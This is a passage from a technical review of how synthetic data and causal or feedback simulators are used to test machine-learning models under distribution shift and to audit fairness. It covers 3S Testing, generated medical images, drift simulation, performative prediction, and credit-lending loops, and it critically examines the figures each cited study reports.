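The researchers also balanced both datasets so that half the patients had died, although 94% of patients in the full American data survived. This removed any label shift, a likely difference between the countries, before the test began. Balancing also changes what the accuracy figure means. A model with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 40% has an accuracy of 75% in balanced data, but only 62% if 6% of patients die. The experiment thus supports 3S for a covariate shift when some well-chosen features are known, but does not show how well 3S would have predicted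 performance among British patients at their actual death rate.

A second experiment moved from Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil to patients in the north. The mean error was 0.045 for 3S and 0.226 for the southern test score. The advantage of 3S was less uniform than in the first experiment. For a neural network, its error was 0.178, compared with 0.033 for one of the specialised methods.

Van Breugel and colleagues also tested shifts in one feature at a time, without a target population. On the Adult data, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for 3S, 5.9 for adding the shift to the real values and 15.9 for resampling the test set. They made the reference data by resampling a much larger real dataset under the same rule that 3S uses, so the comparison tests the generator, not whether populations really shift that way.

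### Fidelity scores

Developers usually choose a generator by its fidelity, or how closely its records match real ones. A generator can have high overall fidelity and still badly misrepresent one group. When van Breugel and colleagues compared three generators on the Adult data, CTGAN scored best on all three fidelity measures. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points in four racial groups, but by 17.6 points in the group that made up 9% of the population. The other two generators were worse in every group, so choosing by fidelity would have led a developer to the best of the three, but the developer could not have detected the large error in that one group from the scores.

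Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, found a similar problem with four generators trained on a simulated cohort of 50,000 people at risk of heart disease. All four reproduced the overall distribution of each variable, but within levels of social disadvantage, rates of conditions such as diabetes were further from the original. Kuo and colleagues then trained risk models on the synthetic records and measured their calibration slope, which should equal 1, on the original cohort. For the best generator, the slope was off by only 0.05 overall, but by 0.15 to 0.35 at every level of disadvantage. A model trained on the original records was off by 0.04 to 0.08. The study tested synthetic training data, but a synthetic test set would contain the same distorted relations.

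How well synthetic records work for training is a poor guide to how well they work for testing. In the intensive-care study by Ibrahim and colleagues, training on one generator's records instead of real ones changed AUROC by about 0.003, while testing on them changed it by 0.019. They explain that generators tend to smooth out rare patterns, and that a model can adapt to this only during training. The same generator also produced the records that were hardest to tell from real ones, yet a different generator gave the most accurate test results overall.

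*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical result which suggests that synthetic records should be judged by whether the model's losses on them match its losses on real records. Records can look realistic without meeting this condition. The paper divides all possible records into regions of similar people and, in each region, takes the average difference between the model's loss on a synthetic record and its loss on a real one. The model's true error can be lower than its error on synthetic data by at most the average of these differences across the population.

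Calculating the differences requires real outcomes in each region, so a region without labelled records cannot be checked. The method Hoang Thanh and colleagues derive from the result also takes each region's share of the population from the generator, so it has no independent figure to correct the shares if the generator produces too few members of a group.

Privacy protection can further reduce accuracy. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) examined synthetic records made with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person has much influence on the data. Fairness measures differed from those on the original data by less than 0.1 on average, which the paper describes as accurate enough for auditing. That may be enough to detect a gap of 30 percentage points, but an error near 0.1 (10 percentage points) would be twice the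 five-point limit that Giguere and colleagues used for demographic parity.

### Ensembles and intervals

3S can use several generators, because a single generator's output doesn't show where it is wrong. Developers train K generators from different random starting points, produce a test set from each and score the model on every set. The estimate is the mean of the K scores, and the interval extends two standard deviations on either side. If five generators give accuracies of 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%, the estimate is 80% and the interval runs from 76.8% to 83.2%.

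Van Breugel and colleagues checked these intervals over 20 random splits of the data. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test set and contained the reference value more often. When a group had fewer than ten real records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data. The other 3S experiments used only one generator, to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

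An ensemble measures disagreement between generators, so it cannot reveal an error they all share. The generators can share errors because they have the same design and learn from the same records. In the group where CTGAN was off by 17.6 points, the reported spread was only ±0.3 points, and an interval based on that spread would have missed the true accuracy by a wide margin. Using different types of generator, each trained on a different resample of the test set, would make shared errors less likely but could not rule them out.

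The worst option is to treat synthetic records as real. Suppose a generator turns 20 real records into 2,000 synthetic ones, and the model is right on 80% of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the original 20 records. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, reports that such calculations produce bias and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals. It also recommends measuring fidelity separately for each group, and adds that generators are especially likely to overfit small groups. If that happened here, many of the 2,000 records could be near-copies of the same 20 people.

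Real records can correct some of the error. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes methods that use them to remove bias or limit the influence of poor synthetic data. For a very small group, though, the simplest correction does not help. It estimates the bias as the synthetic score minus the group's real score, then subtracts that bias from the synthetic score, which leaves the real score with all its sampling error. A useful correction has to use information from other groups, so it again assumes that the groups are alike.

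### Generated medical images

Medical image datasets also have too few examples from small groups, and image generators can produce a picture for any combination of attributes. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, trained a generator on about 500,000 skin images. They then generated 81,600 pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 850 for each of 96 combinations of sex, age group and skin type. They tested three existing classifiers on these pictures and on real images from the MILK10K dataset.

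The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest true-positive rates across groups, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Sex: real | Sex: generated | Age: real | Age: generated | Skin type: real | Skin type: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6.2 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 3.3 |
| MelaNet | 8.8 | 1.2 | 62.8 | 42.9 | 34.0 | 13.2 |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 15.7 | 9.9 | 22.2 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.1 |

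Results on real and generated images agreed best for sex. On both kinds of image, DeepGuide and MelaNet detected more melanomas in men, and SkinLesionDensenet detected more in women. For skin type, Watanabe and colleagues report that the three classifiers ranked in the same order by performance on both kinds of image. MelaNet's overall detection rates also converged to similar levels as they added more images.

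That agreement is too weak for a fairness audit. For all three classifiers, the skin type with the highest detection rate differed between the real and generated images, and so did the skin type with the lowest. MelaNet did best on the lightest skin type in the real images and on the darkest in the generated ones.

Results by age were even less consistent between real and generated images. MelaNet detected more melanomas in older people on both, but its detection rates did not fully match. SkinLesionDensenet's detection rate was lowest at around age 70 on real images and around age 30 on generated ones. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the broad age groups contain too much variation and that the generator needs more detailed labels. Image quality was also best for people in their fifties and sixties, who were well represented in the training data.

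The generated images showed a smaller gap than the real images in eight of the nine comparisons. Smoothing by the generator could explain this, but so could noise in the real data, because the difference between the highest and lowest of several rates tends to grow when some groups have few images. The size of a gap in generated images is therefore hard to interpret. Every generated image showed melanoma, so the test could not measure false-positive rates or equalized odds.

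Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, looked more directly at when generated images beat a small real test set. Their classifiers detected Covid-19 in slices of chest CT scans. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 when every prediction is correct, and used a large real test set as the reference:

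| Size of group in the small real test set | Average error, real images | Average error, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,500 slices | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 slices or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

For the seven groups that Ibrahim and colleagues could rank, the ranking from the generated images matched the reference exactly (a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real set). They suggest using generated images to find the groups that need attention, then measuring performance on whichever source is more accurate for a group of that size. They warn that the cutoff of 1,500 slices applies only to their generator.

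The cutoff of 1,500 slices corresponds to only around 17 people, because the small test set had about 90 slices per patient. The comparison again favoured the generator, which had trained on about 72% of the slices from which the researchers drew both real test sets. The generator also had weak control over age. A separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the generated images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. It recognised the requested sex in about 85%. An auditor who asked for 1,000 scans of people over 80 could not be sure that most of them showed the features of that age.

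## Simulators that model how the data arise

3S Testing cannot simulate concept shift. A simulator built from a structural causal model can, because it has a separate equation for each variable. Developers can change a coefficient in one equation, leave the other equations unchanged, and generate the resulting records. The reliability of the test depends on whether the equations describe the real causes, which is harder to check than whether the records look realistic.

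### Building the simulator

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, give a complete procedure, which has five steps:

1. **Specify or learn the graph.** The graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Experts can draw it, or an algorithm can infer it from the data. The Peter–Clark algorithm, which the paper uses, removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once certain other variables are held constant. The data often leave the direction of some arrows open, so analysts add facts they already know, for example that nothing else in a survey can cause a person's age.

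2. **Fit each equation.** A numeric variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus random noise. A categorical variable has a logistic equation, which turns a weighted sum of its causes into probabilities. Variables without causes in the graph come from their own observed distributions.

3. **Check the output against real data.** The simulated records should have similar relations between variables and a similar distribution for each variable. The model under test should also get about the same scores on them as on real held-out records.

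4. **Change a coefficient.** If β is the fitted coefficient, the new one is β′ = (1 + δ) × β. At δ = −0.35 the link is 35% weaker, and at δ = −1 it is gone.

5. **Score the unchanged model at each δ.** The breaking point is the smallest change that pushes performance below a limit set in advance.

A 35% weaker coefficient does not mean a 35% lower probability. Suppose employees whose mental health never interferes with their work have log-odds of −1 of seeking treatment, and frequent interference adds 3. The probability of seeking treatment is 27% without interference and 88% with frequent interference. With δ = −0.35, frequent interference adds only 1.95, and the 88% drops to 72%. Experts therefore need to see the probabilities rather than δ, as they do for changes in testing policy.

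### A breaking point in a mental-health survey

Lafrance and colleagues applied the procedure to a survey of mental health among technology workers. About half of the respondents had sought treatment, and a classifier made of many decision trees used 22 answers to predict which ones had. In the scenario, employees come to see professional care as inaccessible or useless, so those whose condition interferes with their work seek treatment less often. The researchers simulated this by weakening the link from work interference to treatment in 20 steps, from δ = 0 to δ = −0.5.

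They measured the classifier mainly by its positive predictive value, which they call precision. Guessing would give a precision of about 0.5, and they required 0.7, which is 40% higher. In the main run, precision fell below 0.7 at a δ of about −0.35. Over 50 repeats, the δ at which this happened averaged −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to −0.21.

The exact figure is less certain than it looks. The paper also gives scores for separate samples of 500 simulated records at each step, and these move up and down:

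| δ | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 |
| −0.150 | 0.683 |
| −0.175 | 0.749 |
| −0.300 | 0.644 |
| −0.350 | 0.717 |
| −0.500 | 0.688 |

Precision is already below 0.7 at δ = −0.15, but above 0.7 at the reported breaking point. With roughly 250 to 300 positive predictions per sample, each precision estimate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. A straight line fitted to all 21 estimates falls by only 2.6 points for each 0.1 decrease in δ, so an ordinary sampling error can move the breaking point by 0.1. Changing the limit by 0.02 has a similar effect, since the fitted line crosses 0.70 at δ = −0.30, 0.72 at −0.23 and 0.68 at −0.38.

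The interval measures only the randomness of the simulator, because Lafrance and colleagues drew new records with a new random seed in each repeat. To include the uncertainty in the survey as well, they would have to resample the respondents, refit the equations and find the breaking point again each time.

The simulated change also seems to differ from the story. If only employees with work interference turned away from care, treatment would become rarer among people the classifier predicts to be treated and stay about as common among the rest. But the published scores imply that, between the first five steps and the last five, the treated share fell from 78% to 67% among people with a positive prediction and rose from 19% to 25% among people with a negative one. The overall share treated hardly changed. A likely reason for the difference is that the multiplier shrinks negative coefficients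 as well as positive ones, which pulls the treatment rates for all answers towards the middle. To simulate the story, developers would lower the treatment rate only for people who report interference.

Another limitation is that the equations are linear. If interference led to treatment mainly among employees with good health benefits, a linear equation without that interaction would spread the effect over everyone. The overall fit is somewhat reassuring, since the classifier had a precision of 0.796 on both real and simulated records. The root mean square error of approximation, the usual measure of fit for relations between variables, was 0.068, which meets the limit of 0.08 that Lafrance and colleagues chose but not the stricter 0.06 often used in psychology. As with the synthetic records for small groups, good overall fit would not reveal an error confined to one group, and the paper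 has no results by gender or age. The same simulated records could be used to calculate these, but each group's equations would need checking first.

### Comparisons with monitors, feature importance and noise

Lafrance and colleagues ran several drift monitors on the simulated data and found that none gave a reliable warning. Monitors that use only the features could not have done so, because the scenario leaves the features' distribution unchanged. One monitor raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps. The researchers attribute these alarms to sampling noise across 22 features, which suggests that the alarm limit was too low for a fair test.

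Some of the stability checks also gave worse results than the paper describes. It reports that p-values for the treatment variable stayed well above 0.05 at every step, but one was 0.004. The age distribution differed from the reference data with p below 0.05 at a third of the steps, when chance alone would give about one in twenty. This difference did not grow with δ, so the drift probably did not cause it. Either the reference sample was unusual or the simulator reproduced ages imperfectly.

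A monitor that uses outcomes first raised an alarm at δ = −0.15 when outcomes were available immediately. With a week's delay the first alarm came at −0.25, and with a month's delay it came too late to appear. These results depend on the assumed speed of the change, which takes about five weeks in total at 300 records a day. Attitudes to mental-health care would more plausibly change over years, in which case a month's delay would matter little.

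The researchers compared the simulation with SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They weakened the links from the five features with the highest SHAP values, one at a time, and only work interference had a breaking point before δ = −0.5. They conclude that simulation can distinguish features that SHAP cannot. But work interference also had by far the highest SHAP value, 2.06 compared with 0.34 for the next feature. A developer using SHAP would therefore have worried about the same feature, but without the simulation's estimate of how much the link could weaken before the breaking point.

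Lafrance and colleagues also compared the causal change with simple noise, made by shuffling the work-interference answers among people. At the last step, precision was 0.688 with the causal change, which halved the coefficient, and 0.545 with shuffling, which covered every answer and so destroyed the link entirely. A fairer comparison is with half the answers shuffled, where precision was 0.701, nearly the same as with the causal change. However, shuffling also breaks the feature's relations with the other features.

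Several graphs can fit the same data, so the researchers repeated the test with three others. The breaking points were about −0.35, −0.30 and −0.40, the last from a graph with a deliberately implausible arrow from treatment to employer benefits. All three fall within the range that random sampling produced with the original graph. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on distant parts of the graph. But the test always weakened the same link from interference to treatment, so it could not show what would happen if that link were not causal.

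The strong relation between interference and seeking treatment may come partly from the wording of the survey. The survey asked about interference only "if you have a mental health condition", so people without a condition could skip the question, and they would rarely have sought treatment. The researchers treated missing answers as a separate category. A survey at one point in time also cannot establish whether interference or treatment came first, as Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge.

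To check the procedure against a known answer, they ran it on LUCAS, an artificial dataset about lung cancer, and the algorithm recovered its graph exactly. They did not compare any simulated shift with a real later one, such as a new round of the survey. The study therefore identifies a feature the classifier relies on heavily, but it gives no evidence that the link will weaken by a third or that precision would fall to 0.7 if it did.

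### Adding time dependence

The simulator for the mental-health survey generates each record independently. Real records that arrive in sequence are often related, for example when a heatwave affects a week of hospital admissions or a faulty sensor affects a day of readings. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal simulator that includes such relations.

CaDrift adds memory in two ways. Variables without causes in the graph follow a moving average:

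new value = (1 − α) × previous value + α × random draw + noise

The noise in all numeric variables also carries over from one record to the next:

new noise = ρ × previous noise + random error

In the main experiments, α was 0.05, so a variable kept 95% of its previous value, and ρ was 0.5, so the effect of a random disturbance halved from one record to the next. These effects passed through the graph to other variables and to the outcome.

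Barboza and colleagues tested five simulated features and an outcome for correlation over time. All six variables showed it when noise carried over from one time step to the next, even at ρ = 0.1, but none did without the carry-over. Every variable in two real datasets, on electricity and weather, was also correlated over time.

Correlation over time makes a test less precise than its number of records suggests. If a model's errors followed the noise equation with ρ = 0.5, an average over 300 consecutive records would be only as precise as one over 100 independent records:

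300 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 100

A developer who tests on independent records may therefore expect a much steadier performance curve than the model will have in use.

In CaDrift, the user can change the distribution of a starting variable to produce covariate shift, or change an equation to produce concept shift. Either change can be abrupt or gradual, and an old pattern can return. CaDrift can also imitate equipment failures by setting values in a small share of records regardless of their usual causes.

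Covariate shift caused no visible fall in accuracy in two of the test datasets. Barboza and colleagues consider this the expected result because the relation between causes and effects stayed the same. This does not always hold, since errors changed after covariate shifts in their own tests with numeric outcomes. Some of their concept shifts also changed both the rule for assigning classes and the equation for one feature, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to either change alone.

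Most of the classifiers in these experiments kept learning as records arrived, so their recovery after each shift is not evidence of how a fixed model would perform. The learning models also depended on receiving outcomes promptly. When outcomes arrived 100 records late and for only half the records, the best method's average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 72.1%.

CaDrift draws its graphs and equations at random instead of fitting them to real data. It can test whether a method handles many kinds of drift, but it does not represent any particular hospital or bank. Barboza and colleagues leave fitting CaDrift to real datasets for future work.

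### When the model changes its own population

The shifts in the tests so far would have happened whichever model the developers used, but a model's predictions can also cause a shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

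If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using it, the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

performative risk = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

An ordinary shift test can score many models on one shifted dataset, but here each model needs its own, and a small change to the model may change the data.

One of the examples in the paper shows what follows. People are of two types, and the chance of the outcome is:

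- ½ + μ + εθ for one type
- ½ − μ − εθ for the other

The model predicts an outcome rate of ½ + θ for the first type and ½ − θ for the second, and ε measures how strongly predictions influence outcomes. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before anyone uses a model, the outcome rate for the first type is ½ + μ, or 70%, so training on past data gives θ = 0.2 and a prediction of 70%. Once the model is in use, the rate rises by εθ to 74%, so a model that was perfectly calibrated on held-out data now underestimates it.

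Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. After more rounds, both the prediction and the rate settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call the model at this point performatively stable, because retraining would no longer change it. They prove that retraining reaches such a point under certain mathematical conditions, including that the population does not respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

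A stable model may not have the lowest loss. In the example, the average squared error is 0.1875 at the stable point but 0.1833 for a model that predicts 83%. That model overstates the actual rate, which is then about 77%, but its prediction pushes the rate further from 50% and so makes outcomes easier to predict. When the outcome is default or illness, a developer would hardly want to reduce error in this way. A simulation with feedback should therefore report what happens to people as well as how well the model predicts.

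This framework assumes that a given model leads to the same population whenever developers deploy it. Credit histories violate this assumption because last year's loans affect this year's scores. A simulator of credit histories therefore has to keep the population's history from one round to the next.

### A lending loop, step by step

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, note that most fairness criteria assume an unchanging process behind the data. An influential alternative for lending comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, and the change in a group's average score is:

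sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score × chance of a loan × average change after a loan)

Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points and a default takes away 100. If 55% of people with a score of 500 would repay, a loan changes their scores by an average of 0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 100 = −17.5 points. For people at 650, of whom 85% would repay, the average change is +27.5 points. Each group has 100 people:

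| Score | Chance of repayment | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 85% | 20 | 80 |
| 500 | 55% | 60 | 20 |
| 450 | 45% | 20 | 0 |

The lender's model uses a cutoff of 500 for group A and 650 for group B. The loop then runs as follows:

1. **Test the model once.** It approves 80 people in each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. Among people who would repay, it approves 85% in group A and 86% in group B. On these two measures, a one-shot test finds almost no unfairness.

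2. **Resolve the loans.** In group A, 17 of the 20 borrowers at 650 repay and move to 700, and 3 default and drop to 550. Of the 60 at 500, 33 repay and move to 550, and 27 default and drop to 400. In group B, 68 borrowers move to 700 and 12 drop to 550.

3. **Update the population.** Group A's average score falls from 520 to 515, while group B's rises from 620 to 642.

4. **Test the same model on the new population.** It now approves 53 people in group A and 68 in group B, a parity gap of 15 percentage points. The true-positive rates are 68% and 77%, assuming that the chance of repayment changes by 10 points for every 50 points of score.

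The cutoffs have not changed. The loans themselves moved 27 members of group A to a score at which the model refuses them.

An alternative model with one cutoff of 650 for everyone would fail the first test badly. Over two years, however, the comparison depends on the measure:

| | Cutoffs of 500 and 650 | One cutoff of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 approval rates, A and B | 80% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
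| Group A's average score after year 1 (520 at the start) | 515 | 525.5 |
| Gap in average scores after year 1 (100 at the start) | 127 | 116.5 |
| Year 2 approval rates, A and B | 53% and 68% | 17% and 68% |
| Loans repaid by group A in two years | 90 | 33 |

The single cutoff is better for group A's average score, but it gives the group far fewer loans. If those loans paid for education or a car to get to work, a small fall in the average score might be worth accepting.

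A lender could have a reason to choose the separate cutoffs. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, it loses money on group A's borrowers at 500. But if it has to equalise approval rates and group A makes up less than a sixth of applicants, those losses cost less than refusing profitable borrowers in group B. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when a disadvantaged group is small enough, demographic parity can lead to so much lending that the group's average score falls. Equal opportunity can have the same effect under somewhat different conditions.

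Depending on the groups, either criterion can raise the average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal opportunity can even lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. Maximising profit alone never lowers the average score in this model, but this result depends on the assumption that lenders need a higher chance of repayment than borrowers do to benefit from a loan. Both criteria are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay.

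In the main version of the model, being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score. Liu and colleagues also show how to add such an effect, which can reverse the result. The two policies in the example differ only for the 60 people at 500, who lose 17.5 points on average if they get a loan. If a refusal lowered a person's score by more than 17.5 points, the separate cutoffs would be better for group A's average score. With a 25-point drop, for instance, the average would fall by 10 points under the separate cutoffs and by 14.5 under the single one. Liu and colleagues consider the real effect of a refused credit application small compared with that of a default. A developer who is unsure how large the effect is can report the value at which the comparison reverses, which is easier to judge than a single prediction.

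### Longer simulations

The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats delayed impact as a case of performative prediction. Later simulators run the loop for many rounds and add other responses. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes Google software that simulated 100 rounds of lending. One lender maximised profit, and another maximised profit while keeping the groups' true-positive rates equal. The second lender widened the gap in credit scores but gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. The two-year example showed the same conflict between measures.

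The simulations also showed that two groups can have equal true-positive rates in every round but unequal rates overall. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay in one year, and 40% in the next. If the first group has 100 people who would repay in the first year and 20 in the second, its overall rate is 73%. If the other group has 20 and then 100, its rate is 47%. An audit that combines several years could show a large gap that was absent from every yearly audit.

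Srinivasan adds that a lender's own records are incomplete because only people who received loans can repay or default. Even the one-shot test in the lending example would be hard to carry out with such records, since it uses the repayment chances of people the lender refused. The simulator uses assumed values for those chances.

People can also stop applying. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who leave after repeated refusals that they consider unjust, or after seeing how their peers were treated. In *Simulating Eutopia*, by Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), the number of applications depends on a group's wealth and past approvals. The study simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on the Adult census data, and compares lenders trained with different goals.

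The clearest case is a lender that approved nearly everyone. Its approval rates for men and women were therefore almost equal, but men's wealth grew about ten times as much as women's. Men started out wealthier and so applied more often, and being approved encouraged them to apply again. Comparing approval rates among applicants could not detect this, because the difference is in who applies.

A more selective lender, trained to equalise true-positive rates, had a similar problem. The difference in approval rates fell to about one percentage point, but the final wealth gap was 1,087 in the simulator's units, close to the 1,181 under a lender that only maximised profit. Men applied four times as often as women, and the share of women receiving a loan each period fell from a peak of about 5–7% to 1.8%. When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap directly, it shrank to 47, and the lender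 still earned about two thirds of the maximum profit.

The simulator's assumptions favour that last policy. A borrower who defaults loses no wealth, so lending to people who cannot repay costs the lender money but never the borrower. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a default harms the borrower, so generous lending can leave borrowers worse off. Palit and colleagues also set by hand how strongly people respond to past approvals, using the same value for both groups. They argue that any difference between the groups must therefore come from the lender's policy, but the groups' unequal starting wealth also affects how often each group applies.

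Some of the averages hide large differences between runs. For a lender trained to raise the lower of the two groups' true-positive rates, the wealth gap averaged 208 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1,329. The standard deviation could not exceed about 660 if every gap were recorded as a positive number, so men were probably ahead in some runs and women in others, with the gaps partly cancelling out. The low average therefore does not mean that a typical run was nearly equal.

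Assumptions about behaviour can reverse a result. In a 2020 study covered by VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, fairness constraints helped only when a "leg-up" effect, where approval improves people's later prospects, was stronger than a "lack of motivation" effect, where easier approval makes people try less hard to qualify. Other decision-makers may matter too, since someone refused by one bank can go to another. *MAFE* (2025), which presents a set of simulators with several interacting decision-makers, criticises earlier platforms for assuming central control and oversimplifying social behaviour.

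Real data could settle some of these questions, but Palit and colleagues explain why suitable data are scarce. Ordinary credit datasets come from one approval rule at one time, so they do not show how people would respond to a different rule. To measure that response directly, a lender might have to try rules it expects to harm borrowers. A lender that has already changed its cutoffs could instead check the simulator against its own history, by running it from the date of the change and comparing the predicted applications, approvals and defaults with the actual ones.

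## Simulated tests of methods for correcting bias

Developers who find an unfair gap between groups can try to correct it by reweighting or editing the training data, adding a fairness constraint to training, or adjusting the finished model's outputs, for example by giving each group its own threshold. Simulated tests of these corrections evaluate a method rather than a single finished model, so testers train a new model for each scenario. They can simulate a shift in the training data, the test data or both.

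Retraining removes some of the guarantees that hold for fixed models. Demographic shift cannot change a fixed model's error rates within a group, but it can change which model the training produces. Suppose a model sees only a laboratory value. In each of two groups, 40% of people have a low value, 20% a medium one and 40% a high one. The chance of illness is 10% at a low value and 90% at a high value in both groups, but at a medium value it is 70% in group A and 30% in group B. A model trained to make as few errors as possible flags medium values only if most of the people who have them are ill, and that depends on the mix of groups:

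| Group B's share of the training data | Illness among people with a medium value | Values flagged | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | Medium and high | 93% | 91% |
| 80% | 38% | High only | 67% | 78% |

The gap in true-positive rates grows from 1 point to 12, although the data within each group are the same.

### A grid of 81 populations

Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, built an auditing program, later named the Fairness Auditor, that tests a correction on many versions of one dataset. It works as follows:

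1. **Set the new totals.** One group's share of the population and the share of people with the outcome each run from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, which gives 81 scenarios.
2. **Fill in the combinations.** Iterative proportional fitting rescales the rows and columns of the original table of groups and outcomes, in turn, until they match the new totals.
3. **Draw the records.** The program can use any generator, but in this study it resampled real records with replacement.
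4. **Train and test.** In each scenario, 70% of the records serve for training and 30% for testing. The researchers repeated this ten times, with and without the correction.

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes. If half of the new population must be women and half must be high earners, the fitting assigns high incomes to 66% of men and 34% of women. The odds of a high income are still 3.9 times as high for men as for women, because rescaling rows and columns never changes this ratio. All 81 populations therefore have the same strength of association between group and outcome.

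Bhanot and colleagues tested a correction called reweighing, which removes this association between group and outcome from the training data. Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually have it. In the example, a high-earning woman's record gets a weight of 1.48 and a high-earning man's gets 0.75. The researchers judged the result by equalized odds, using the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, with a limit of 0.1.

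On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, the models predicted death within 30 days, and the groups were Black and white patients. Reweighing kept the gap between the groups within the limit in most scenarios but failed in some, such as when 70% of patients survived and most were white. Some of the successes are weak evidence that reweighing works. When 10% or 90% of patients survived, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients who died and patients who survived) was close to 0.5 with or without reweighing, and a model that predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone has almost no gap to correct.

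On the Adult census data, with women and men as the groups, reweighing failed in almost all scenarios. With equal numbers of women and men, it narrowed the gap when 10% to 70% of people had low incomes and widened it when more did. That change occurred close to the original data's share of about 75%. Balanced accuracy also fell. Equalized odds is not quite the goal of reweighing, but results were also poor for the ratio of the groups' positive rates, which is closer to that goal.

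The design also allows copies of the same record to appear in both the training and test data. If a dataset has 500 records of some combination and a scenario needs 10,000, each record appears about 20 times, and nearly every test record has a copy in the training data. A random forest, the type of model used here, can partly memorise such records. Splitting the original records before resampling would prevent this overlap.

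The 2022 study also trained and tested each model on the same population. This shows whether reweighing would work for a hospital that trained its own model, but not whether a corrected model would stay fair at another hospital. The 2023 version of the Fairness Auditor shifts training and test data at the same time. It also adds a Deviation Metric, which measures how a correction affects fairness and performance under these shifts, and an interactive report for comparing corrections. *Synthetic data generation and evaluation for fairness* (Bhanot, 2023) concludes that results varied between datasets and that bias increased under certain shifts.

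### Searching for extreme cases

A grid can miss a bad result that lies between its points. *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift* (Bhanot, Wei and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid with the Adversarial Auditor, which uses multi-objective Bayesian optimization. After each scenario, the auditor updates a statistical estimate of how the results depend on the proportions, then chooses the next scenario that looks most promising. With two objectives, such as low accuracy and high unfairness, it keeps every scenario that no other scenario beats on both.

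The search can also vary three proportions freely across the four combinations of group and outcome, whereas the grid sets only two totals. This may be why even random scenarios produced more extreme results than the grid on the Adult data. Each approach had 81 tries. Of the three search algorithms, two matched or beat random choice on the Adult data and two clearly beat it on MIMIC-III, but only one did both.

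The Adversarial Auditor trains one model and then resamples the test data within each combination of group and outcome. This resampling cannot change a fixed model's equalized odds except through sampling error, so the search partly selects for unlucky samples. Balanced accuracy can change, but its limits follow from the original test results. If the two groups' true-positive rates are 60% and 80% and their true-negative rates are 70% and 90%, balanced accuracy will stay between 65% and 85% for any mix.

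The paper's example of a dangerous scenario has a balanced accuracy of 0.54 and an equalized odds gap of 0.39. Its four proportions add up to 1.47 instead of 1. If the program rescaled them, the smallest combination would have about 117 of the 1,500 sampled records, and its error rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Most of the 39-point gap would then have been in the original test data, where developers could have found it without a search. The method would be more useful if it retrained the model for each scenario, or if it also changed the features within each combination.

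### Judging a correction against unbiased data

A test set drawn from biased historical records has the same bias. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by starting with data they treat as unbiased, adding bias to only the training part, and testing the corrected model on the untouched part. In one of their examples, tests on biased data suggested that a correction improved accuracy more as they added more bias, but accuracy on the unbiased data hardly improved.

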